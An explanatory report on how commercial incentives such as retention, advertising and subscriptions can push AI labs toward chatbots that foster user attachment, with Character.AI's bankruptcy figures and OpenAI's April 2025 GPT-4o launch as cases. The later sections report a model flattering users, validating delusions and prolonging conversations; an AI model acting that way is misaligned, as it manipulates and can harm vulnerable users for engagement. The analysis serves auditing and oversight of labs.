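# Commercial incentives that reward attachment to AI chatbots, and how a lab can show it is not optimizing for it

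## What it means for a lab to optimize for attachment

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude is another. Both run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of writing. The companies that train these models are called labs. People use chatbots to write code and letters and to look things up, and some also talk to them about their day, their marriage or their health.

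Some of those users grow fond of the chatbot, and fondness brings them back. A company that earns more when users return therefore has a reason to welcome it. A lab may end up making models that foster such bonds, including ones users cannot easily loosen, even while its own written policy forbids it. Product leads, board members, auditors and regulators may all have to decide whether a particular lab is doing this, and to do so they need to distinguish a few things that people usually call "engagement".

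### Attachment, dependence, retention and satisfaction

Attachment is an emotional bond that a user feels toward a chatbot. A widower who says good night to a chatbot every evening, and would miss it if the company shut it down, is attached to it. If he also has lunch with his daughter on Sundays and sleeps well, no one needs to step in, and the bond may be doing him good.

Dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the user struggles to reduce, or that displaces other people, judgement or activities. For example, suppose a student runs every text message to her friends past the chatbot before sending it. She has resolved several times to stop, but resumed within a day each time. She is dependent on the chatbot even if she feels no affection for it.

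Retention is the share of users who are still using a product after a set time, such as 90 days. An accountant who asks about one spreadsheet formula in March and another in June counts as retained, though she would readily switch to a competitor. Satisfaction is how much users say they like an answer or a product when asked. A tourist who has the chatbot translate a menu, taps the thumbs-up button and never opens the app again is satisfied but not retained.

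The labs' terms don't match these exactly. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. That is close to dependence and doesn't cover the widower. So a lab could truthfully report very little emotional reliance and still be choosing its models for the bonds they create.

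A lab optimizes for attachment when its way of training or choosing models systematically favours those that create attachment, whether or not anyone intends it. This definition deliberately includes harmless bonds, because a process that favours bonds does not automatically stop when a bond turns into dependence. Any limit has to come from outside that process.

### How a lab trains and releases a model

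A new language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Labs improve it partly through preference training, which pushes the model toward answers people prefer. In the common version, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one, many thousands of times. Engineers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. A lab can also use reactions from live users, such as thumbs-up clicks. Either way, people usually judge a single answer or a short exchange, and they can't yet judge how six months of similar answers will affect them.

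Before a new version goes to everyone, the lab can run an A/B test, in which it gives the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, then compares how the groups behave. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the versions. A launch rule sets the conditions the new version has to meet, for instance that users rate it at least as highly as the old one and return at least as often. Even a small percentage difference can affect many people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI estimate of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025, and one percentage point of that is five million people.

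Retention and active-user counts measure whether people use a product, but not why. If 1,000 people sign up in January and 400 of them are still using the product 90 days later, retention is 40%. Daily or weekly active users are the number of different people who use the product in a day or a week, so someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who talks until three in the morning. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also wrote that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That inference is sound for the accountant but fails for the student, who returns far more often. Ignoring time spent removes a reward for long sessions, but habit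 can still raise the daily return numbers that a lab tracks.

### Deliberate targeting, unintended selection, toleration

A lab can arrive at models that create attachment by three routes, and they call for different evidence.

In deliberate targeting, a company aims to make users feel close to the product so that they stay, and writes that goal into a plan, a bonus scheme or the instructions for training. The maker of a companion app (a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or role-play) may do this openly, since customers are paying for the bond. The maker of a general-purpose assistant would have reason to hide it.

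Unintended selection can happen without such a plan. The lab tries many versions of its chatbot and keeps those that do well on ratings or retention. If some versions do well partly because users bond with them, attachment rises with each round, even though everyone involved can sincerely believe they are only trying to make a better product.

A little arithmetic makes this precise. Write each candidate's retention, measured against the average candidate, as R = u + a, where u is the part that comes from usefulness and a is the part that comes from attachment. When a lab picks a version for its high R, the attachment it should expect to get along with it is, on a straight-line prediction,

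expected a = R × Cov(a, R) / Var(R)

Here Var(R) measures how widely the candidates differ in retention, and Cov(a, R) measures how much attachment and retention vary together. As an invented example, if u and a vary independently with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points, then Cov(a, R) is 0.36 and Var(R) is 1. When a version's retention is one point above average, about a third of that point comes from attachment. If each launch starts from the last winner, these gains from attachment can accumulate.

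By the same formula, a lab could select for retention without increasing attachment. If its candidates hardly differ in the attachment they create, selection will have little effect on it. If the more useful versions tend to be the ones people bond with least, the covariance can drop to zero or below, and choosing for retention would then leave attachment unchanged or even reduce it. OpenAI argued in 2025 that its goals "are aligned with yours" because people who get real help will stay subscribed. This assumes that usefulness accounts for most of the variation in R. That may be true of a particular set of candidate models, and the lab is best placed to test it.

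A lab can only tolerate attachment it knows about. Suppose it adds a memory of past conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and its researchers later find that some users rely on the chatbot in place of friends. Nobody wanted this, and it may have played no part in the decision to launch. But if the lab leaves the feature as it is after the finding, it is tolerating the effect. Doing so for a few weeks while engineers work on a fix is ordinary product development. If the lab ships several more releases with the same known effect, and its revenue benefits, there is little difference between tolerating the effect and deliberately targeting it.

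### What the labs have written down

Several labs publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI has had its Model Spec since 2024, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026.

OpenAI's rule on commercial motives is in the "No other objectives" section of its Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model must not "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue" goals beyond its instructions, and listed "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as the first example. The rule has root authority, so neither users nor the outside developers who build on the model can override it. OpenAI illustrates it with a user on the free plan who wants quick coding hints and help with emails, and who mentions that money is tight. The model can tell this user that the free plan may well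 be enough, but urging them to upgrade would break the rule.

Time spent is separate from upselling, and the October 2025 list of forbidden goals does not name it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the section more broadly, as a commitment about the company's intentions to optimize answers for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". To apply this, someone has to decide which time is "non-beneficial", and reasonable people will disagree about an hour of conversation with a lonely person.

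When OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, it said it had also updated the Spec to make explicit that the model should "support and respect users’ real-world relationships". It also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has reminded users to take breaks during long sessions. On its page about protections for teenagers, OpenAI describes these reminders as a way to keep time spent "intentional and balanced".

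On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced another version of the Spec, built around five values, two of which bear on reliance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The model should also not adopt a point of view merely because the user seems to want to hear it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. The developer of a companion app running on an OpenAI model may have good reason to change them.

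*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage closest to the subject of attachment. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users where they most need it. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model may raise what the user might think on reflection, but it may not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. The widower's case is easy under this guidance, and the model should leave him be. The student's case is harder because she asks for help with a text message but has also said that she wants to stop asking. Guidance would help in a case like hers, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

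Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses in training, consists mostly of explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules reserved for some especially high-stakes matters. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. An auditor can score compliance with a rule against upselling one answer at a time, but needs many conversations to judge a character trait. The trait may still hold up better in situations that no rule-writer foresaw.

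### What a written policy can rule out, and what evidence bears on the rest

OpenAI acknowledges the Spec's limits. It calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it describes the model, not the entire product. It also classes the promise about revenue and time-on-site among commitments that concern "training intent". If the company keeps a promise about intent, it rules out deliberate targeting. Such a promise is useful because an executive who wanted to target attachment would have to contradict a public document that colleagues can read.

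A ban on deliberately optimizing for attachment does not cover training that selects for it unintentionally. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour inconsistent with its Model Spec, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The Spec already contained the words "don’t be sycophantic" when OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew after four days for excessive flattery.

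A lab with a behaviour policy can still tolerate attachment. OpenAI says it treats a conflict between training and its Model Spec as a serious bug, and resolves it by adjusting either the behaviour or the Spec. Adjusting the Spec may be proper when the rule was bad, but it also means a lab can remove the conflict without changing the behaviour. An outsider should therefore keep the old editions and compare them.

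A lab could instead write a policy about its own decisions, such as which metrics may count in favour of a launch or how soon it must act on a finding of harm. Such a policy could cover more, provided someone can check the lab's records.

The evidence that a lab deliberately targeted attachment is in its plans, team goals, bonus terms and definition of the training reward. A lab can also select for attachment without intending to, and in that case even sincere testimony is nearly worthless as evidence. Detecting unintended selection requires the record of launches, including the versions that were rejected, and measurements of how much the candidates differed in the attachment they created. Outsiders have rarely had this evidence. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses internally to decide when to release a model.

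Whether a lab has tolerated attachment depends on what it measured, when it learned the result, and what it did next. This gives a lab a reason not to measure, since it cannot tolerate what it has never found. OpenAI made it harder for itself to claim ignorance when it acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognize signs of "delusion or emotional dependency", and harder still when it made emotional reliance a standard test. From then on, every release should produce a dated result that an auditor can ask to see.

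### The order of the checks

Someone judging a lab can start with how it makes money, because some ways of charging for a chatbot reward attachment much more than others. They can then check which metrics decide whether a model ships, and what preference training rewards. These checks establish whether anything is pushing the models toward attachment. Tests of how a model behaves when a user tries to leave, and measurements of dependence among users, establish whether that pressure has had an effect. With these results, a lab can choose metrics and launch rules that do not reward attachment, open enough of its records for outsiders to confirm that it is not optimizing for attachment, and make promises that carry consequences if broken. Legislators can then set limits that also apply to its competitors.

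## Working out which revenue sources reward attachment

Attachment can keep a user on a chatbot for more months and for more hours each month. Whether the company profits from this depends on how it charges. Most chatbot income comes from flat subscriptions, usage-based prices, advertising, in-app purchases and contracts with businesses. For each source, someone judging a lab can work out how much an extra month of use or an extra hour of chat is worth to the company.

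### What a loyal subscriber is worth

A flat subscription costs the same each month however much the customer uses the product. What it earns depends heavily on churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given month. Companies commonly estimate the lifetime value of a subscriber, meaning the total profit they expect before that person leaves, as

lifetime value = (monthly price − monthly serving cost) / monthly churn

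Serving cost is what the company pays for the computing needed to answer the user's messages. Dividing by churn works because, if 8% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/0.08, or 12.5, months. The formula assumes that churn stays constant, and it ignores overheads, the cost of winning the customer, and the lower value of money received later.

Suppose a chatbot subscription brings in $20 a month, costs $5 a month to serve, and loses 8% of its subscribers each month. The average subscriber stays 12.5 months and has a lifetime value of $187.50. If users grow attached and monthly churn drops to 6%, the average stay rises to almost 17 months and the lifetime value to $250. For a company with a million subscribers, that adds $62.5 million over the time they stay subscribed, without a price rise.

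But attached users may also talk more. If the serving cost rises to $12 at the same time, the lifetime value falls to about $133, and the company would have done better without the attachment. Because churn has fallen by a quarter, the company breaks even when its monthly margin also falls by a quarter, from $15 to $11.25, which happens at a serving cost of $8.75. It can therefore profit from the widower, who only says good night, and lose money on someone who talks to the chatbot for three hours every evening.

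A company gains more from making its customers slightly more loyal when its churn is already low. At 20% monthly churn, the $20 subscriber is worth $75, and cutting churn by two percentage points adds about $8, compared with $62.50 for the same cut from 8%.

### Five ways of charging

To compare the other ways of charging, it helps to split the monthly profit on a user into a fixed part and a part that grows with use:

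lifetime value = (F + h × (r − k)) / monthly churn

Here F is the fixed monthly fee, h is the hours of chat in a month, r is what the company earns from each hour, and k is what it pays to serve that hour. The subscription example fits if k is 25 cents, an ordinary subscriber chats for 20 hours a month, and an attached subscriber chats for 48. A flat subscription earns nothing by the hour, so r is zero. Each extra hour costs the company 25 cents, which it recovers only if that hour makes the subscriber less likely to cancel.

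On a free plan without advertising, F is also zero. These users cost the company more the longer they stay and the more they talk. The company accepts this because it hopes some of them will upgrade, and attachment may be one of the reasons they do.

With usage-based pricing, customers pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes. If that comes to 40 cents an hour, the company makes a profit of 15 cents on each extra hour. Customers who can see the bill rise have a reason to stop, unlike flat-rate subscribers. But labs also sell access this way to outside developers, whose own users may never see a bill. If a developer builds a companion app on a lab's model, the lab earns more for every hour that lonely people spend on the app, even if the lab's own chatbot doesn't encourage attachment. An auditor should ask for usage revenue broken down by type of customer, because examining only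 the lab's own chatbot would miss this income.

Advertising revenue grows with the time users spend chatting, so an extra hour is profitable if its ads earn more than the computing costs. Suppose they earn 30 cents an hour. The ordinary user, at 20 hours a month, then brings in $1 of monthly profit and has a lifetime value of $12.50 at 8% churn. The attached user, at 48 hours, brings in $2.40 a month and has a lifetime value of $40 at 6% churn. Attachment more than triples the value of the ad-supported user, while the same change in behaviour cut the subscriber's value by more than a quarter. If the ads earn only 20 cents an hour, every hour loses money and the company has no incentive to lengthen chats.

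In-app purchases, which are separate payments for things like extra messages or a virtual gift to a character, can reward attachment more directly than any other way of charging. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays the same amount however attached she becomes, but someone who buys gifts could spend $200 in a month. Users who spend more time in the app have more chances to buy, and some of the items may have no value to someone who isn't attached to the chatbot.

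With an enterprise contract, an employer buys access for its staff, often at a fixed price per employee. The employees who use the chatbot do not decide whether to renew. A manager renewing 5,000 licences wants to know whether the chatbot helped employees do their jobs, and will not pay more because they enjoy talking to it. But the manager may also check how many employees use it, so the seller still has some reason to want them to return each week.

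| Way of charging | Worth of an extra month of loyalty | Worth of an extra hour of chat |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Monthly price minus serving cost | A loss, unless it prevents a cancellation |
| Usage-based pricing | Profit on whatever the customer uses that month | Price of the hour minus its serving cost |
| Advertising | The month's ad income minus serving cost | Ad income minus serving cost, which can be negative |
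| In-app purchases | Expected purchases minus serving cost | Expected extra purchases minus serving cost |
| Enterprise contract at a fixed price per employee | Monthly fee minus serving cost, if the employer renews | A loss, unless higher use helps to win the renewal |

Subscriptions reward a company when users stay, but not when they chat for longer. Advertising and in-app purchases can reward both, if an hour of chat earns more than it costs.

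### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI is an app in which people talk with AI characters, many of them for companionship. On 12 October 2026 its maker, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganization. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, submitted a sworn declaration about the company's finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes the declaration in detail.

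Adams reported about 12 million monthly users, who averaged about 120 minutes a day. His predecessor, Karandeep Anand, had earlier reported 20 million users and 80 minutes. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared those 80 minutes with 95 for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. Time spent doesn't prove attachment, but few products are used for so long each day.

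The company lost money throughout. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's reporting on the declaration. Subscriptions peaked at $2.8 million a month and total revenue at $5.3 million. In August 2026 the company was losing $8 to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

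Its early losses match the formula's prediction for a free product without advertising. Rijo's site reported about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024. Two months later the app had 20 million monthly users, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. More than 99% of users therefore did not subscribe, and the app did not yet show them ads, so their long conversations cost the company money and earned it almost nothing. The declaration gives no subscriber count, so outsiders can't use it to calculate churn or tell whether the subscribers who talked most also stayed longest.

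The company then added advertising and in-app purchases, the two kinds of revenue that can rise with the time users spend. It launched advertising in mid-2025, and monthly ad revenue rose from $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. In-app purchases followed in early 2026 and seem to have earned little, because subscriptions and advertising account for all of August's $5.3 million, unless the company counted purchases under one of those headings.

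Even with advertising, the average hour of chat appears to have lost money. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August 2026, or about $7 million a month. August's ad revenue covers 36% of that monthly figure, and all of August's revenue covers about 76%. Some extra hours of chat may still have been profitable, because part of the computing went into adapting models rather than answering users, and a company that has already rented its chips pays very little to use an idle one for another hour.

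Ad revenue was also catching up with computing costs. It had grown fivefold in 13 months, while monthly spending on computing had fallen by about half since 2024. Adams attributed the lower costs to cheaper chips, staff cuts and the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, instead of models built from scratch. If both trends had continued, ad revenue from long chats might soon have covered the cost of running them.

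Between Anand's figures and Adams's, the number of users fell by 40% and the average time per user rose by half. This could have happened because the app began to favour long sessions once it sold advertising, or because casual users left. Over several months from October 2025, the company also barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, and Rijo notes that the filing does not make clear whether the 120-minute average dates from before or after that change. An auditor with access to the records could check whether the same adults spent more time on the app after advertising launched than before.

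Bidders did not offer much for this attention. The company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bid for the platform was just over $32 million in cash plus other consideration. The cash comes to less than $3 per monthly user. Investors had valued the business at $1 billion in 2023. Disney bid a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court planned to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

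Character.AI went bankrupt, but a companion app company with cheaper computing or customers who pay more could still succeed. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. That figure is revenue, not profit.

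### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's advertising business is far larger than Character.AI's but makes up a much smaller part of its owner's income. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue at $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualized figures project recent revenue over a full year, so a burst of holiday shopping inflates them. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Advertising was therefore about 6% of the total at the holiday rate and 4% at the earlier one.

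Advertising revenue is growing fast, however. At the end of August, 200 days after it began selling ads, OpenAI announced that this revenue had reached an annualized $1 billion. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), advertising agencies had said on LinkedIn days earlier that they were not seeing results from the ads. OpenAI's total revenue hardly changed in October and November, so advertising probably matters more to its growth plans than a 4% to 6% share of revenue suggests.

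OpenAI also wants its employees to put short-term revenue ahead of adding users as it prepares to go public, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). Staff could respond by selling more business contracts, which would do little to reward attachment, or by trying to earn more from people who already use ChatGPT for free, such as through advertising.

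The Cyber Monday jump suggests that these advertisers pay to reach shoppers more than for time spent chatting. People are unlikely to have chatted 50% more than usual, but many of them were shopping. A retailer will pay well to appear beside a one-minute question about washing machines, but has little use for an hour of conversation about a divorce. If so, ChatGPT's ads reward OpenAI less for long chats than for getting people to bring it all their questions, and the accountant with her spreadsheet formulas could be as valuable as the widower. Attachment could still raise ad revenue, because someone who opens the app every day out of affection is more likely to ask it about shopping too.

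Most use of ChatGPT's consumer plans is personal, but little of it is openly emotional. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a sample of messages and found that 73% were unrelated to work in June 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. ChatGPT then handled 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% is still around 340 million. The classification also can't identify attachment, since a user may become attached to a chatbot while discussing recipes.

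Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads, and OpenAI has published principles for its own advertising. But a lab that runs no ads still gains from loyal subscribers, so avoiding ads removes only part of the incentive to encourage attachment.

### Costs, lawsuits and business customers

A lab could object that attachment is bad business. Attached users are expensive to serve, some of them or their families may sue, stories of harm damage the brand, and business customers want a tool rather than a friend. These pressures all restrain companies, but to different degrees.

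Serving costs give a company more reason to limit long chats than to limit attachment. It can cap the number of messages or pass long conversations to a cheaper model, which cuts much of the expense while preserving the attachment. The cost per hour can also fall. If it drops from the example's 25 cents to 10, the ordinary subscriber is worth $225 and the attached one, still at 48 hours a month, about $253. At 25 cents, the attached subscriber was worth less than the ordinary one. A lab that relies on the serving-cost argument should redo this calculation each time its computing gets cheaper.

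Character.AI's history shows both the power and the limits of lawsuits. Several families sued, claiming that teenagers had killed or harmed themselves after using the app (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants alongside the company, so both men face personal legal risk. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Rijo adds that the lawsuits and regulators scared investors away.

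Legal costs were only part of the reason Character.AI went bankrupt. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without them. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, while revenue in August was $5.3 million, so the company would still have been losing about $4 million a month without legal costs.

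By the summer of 2025 the company faced lawsuits and a Texas investigation over harm to children, and that autumn it began to close open-ended chat to minors. It had also started selling ads that summer, which gave it a new reason to want adults to stay longer. Legal pressure seems to have worked where plaintiffs could identify a victim and a severe harm. An adult who gradually stops seeing friends is much less likely to sue, and would struggle to prove that a chatbot was the cause.

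Reputation has a similar weakness. When a chatbot invents a court case, the lawyer who relied on it may be in the news within days. Dependence develops slowly and in private, and a dependent user may even recommend the product to others. A lab can therefore get bad publicity for its most visible failures and still profit from less visible ones like dependence.

Business customers probably do more to discourage a lab from making its model flattering when they supply most of its revenue. A model that flatters people will also approve their faulty code and poor contracts, which gives an employer a reason to switch. But the lab can tune one version for businesses and another for the public, and the consumer product team may have its own revenue targets. An auditor should ask for separate accounts for the consumer product, because company-wide figures can obscure where its revenue comes from.

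Investors can weaken all of these restraints. Bot Mutiny summarizes a report in which Koebler argues that many AI companies have costs like Character.AI's, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept raising money, while Google and Meta can also subsidize AI from their advertising businesses. A company funded by investors can lose money on every hour of chat and still benefit from returning users, if having them helps it raise more money. An auditor who finds that long chats are unprofitable should therefore also ask which user numbers the company shows its investors.

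## Checking which numbers decide whether a model ships

Commercial incentives shape a chatbot only through decisions people at the company make, including which version to release. Labs build many candidate versions of a model and release few of them. If they choose partly based on user retention, commercial incentives affect the product even when nobody on the engineering team looks at revenue.

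### Why selecting on retention is a kind of training

Preference training usually relies on reinforcement learning, which pushes a model toward whatever scored well. In the simplest version, every score is either 1 or 0. A 1 makes the model more likely to repeat what it did, and a 0 leaves the model unchanged.

A launch rule based on retention does the same with whole versions. The lab runs an A/B test on each proposed change and keeps the change only if retention rises. A change meant to improve answers about tax may also make the chatbot warmer, and if the warmth brings people back, the lab keeps it.

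A pass-or-fail launch test is a weak form of training because it yields at most one bit of information per candidate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning scores a great many answers to produce a single version. A lab that launches twice a year can't shape its models much this way, but one that tests changes every week can, particularly if its engineers notice what tends to pass and propose more of it.

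Suppose again that a candidate's retention is the sum of two traits, helpfulness and attachment. The traits vary independently among candidates, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The lab tests 20 candidates and releases the one with the highest retention, and nobody is aiming for attachment. On average, the best of 20 draws from a bell curve is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The sum's standard deviation is √2 times that of either trait, so the winner's retention is above average by 1.87 × √2, or about 2.64 of a single trait's standard deviations. Each trait contributes half of that on average, or 1.32. A candidate at that level creates more attachment than about nine in ten of the candidates the lab could have built.

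The expected rise in attachment, by the earlier formula, is the best candidate's expected lead (1.87 for 20 candidates) times the correlation between attachment and measured retention. The formula makes it easy to see how the rise changes when an assumption fails.

| Change to the example | Rise in attachment, in its own standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | 1.32 |
| The lab tests 5 candidates instead of 20 | 0.82 |
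| Attachment varies half as widely as helpfulness | 0.84 |
| Half the variation in measured retention is chance | 0.93 |
| Helpful candidates tend to create less attachment (correlation −0.5) | 0.93 |
| Helpful candidates tend to create more attachment (correlation 0.5) | 1.62 |

Attachment rises in every row of the table, but selection would leave it unchanged if it varied half as widely as helpfulness and the correlation between the two were −0.5, because the effects would cancel. The table also assumes a bell curve. If a few candidates create far more attachment than the rest, the winner is more likely to be one of them, and the table understates the rise. If attachment affects only a small group of users, it hardly changes the average return rate. Selection then does little to increase it, but the same test would also fail to detect serious harm to that group.

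A lab that tests one change at a time gets a similar result more slowly. Suppose each change is as likely to lower retention as to raise it, and the two traits contribute equally, as before. Half the changes pass, and those that pass raise attachment by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the effect such changes have on attachment. After ten tests and about five launches, attachment has risen by 2.8 standard deviations if the effects add up.

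### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one launch decision in unusual detail, and employees have also described it to reporters. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and they asked why usage should matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

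That month Turley oversaw an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

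Engineers had built many versions of the update and picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. The standout was a version that employees came to call HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH still had to pass a review by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tested new versions by talking to them. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

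No formal test supported them. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI chose to launch HH, starting the release on Thursday 24 April and finishing it the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

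The version OpenAI restored, which employees called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so it made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The rollback removed the most flattering version but did not return ChatGPT to how it was before the flattery began.

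The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This count doesn't show how many of the crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI explained the episode twice within about a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter explanation, blamed the training, saying the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. The explanation did not mention that any staff had raised doubts.

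On 2 May OpenAI published the fuller explanation, which also covered the decision to launch. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had indicated the model felt slightly off, and that it had to choose between their impressions and the good test results. The company launched the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and called this decision "the wrong call".

Even this account differs from what employees told the Times. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but the employees described a team with a Slack channel about sycophancy. OpenAI also listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but did not mention that HH's users came back more often. That omission makes the episode look like only a mistake about what people enjoy, when the lab also overrode its own specialists'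 objections to launch a version that did well on retention.

The episode still does not prove that HH shipped because of retention. Users liked HH's answers and also returned to it more, so either result could have been the reason. The flattery came from training, and the most flattering candidate then did best in the A/B test. A better-designed test might have exposed the flattery.

OpenAI promised to formally approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block the launch, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates together with their known limitations. If OpenAI has kept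 the promise about formal approval, an auditor can read a file on the approval of every ChatGPT model launched since then.

### Code Orange

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. It flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

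Staff could have reached the 5% target without fostering attachment, for example by making the app faster or improving search. But they had just learned that the safer model was less popular, and a warmer personality was one of the quickest things they could change. Altman announced that month that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers got a choice of personalities, including "friendly". An auditor who looked only at the launch rules would miss this pressure, because a company-wide goal can influence which candidates engineers build before those rules apply.

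In early December Altman declared a "code red". Newsday reported that his memo asked for more work on speed, reliability and personalization. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that he wanted "better use of user signals" and warns that this could make the models more sycophantic. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had blamed its troubles partly on giving user signals too much weight. A lab can use such signals better without giving them more weight, so the phrase alone doesn't show that OpenAI planned to do so.

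### Whether coming back means it was worth it

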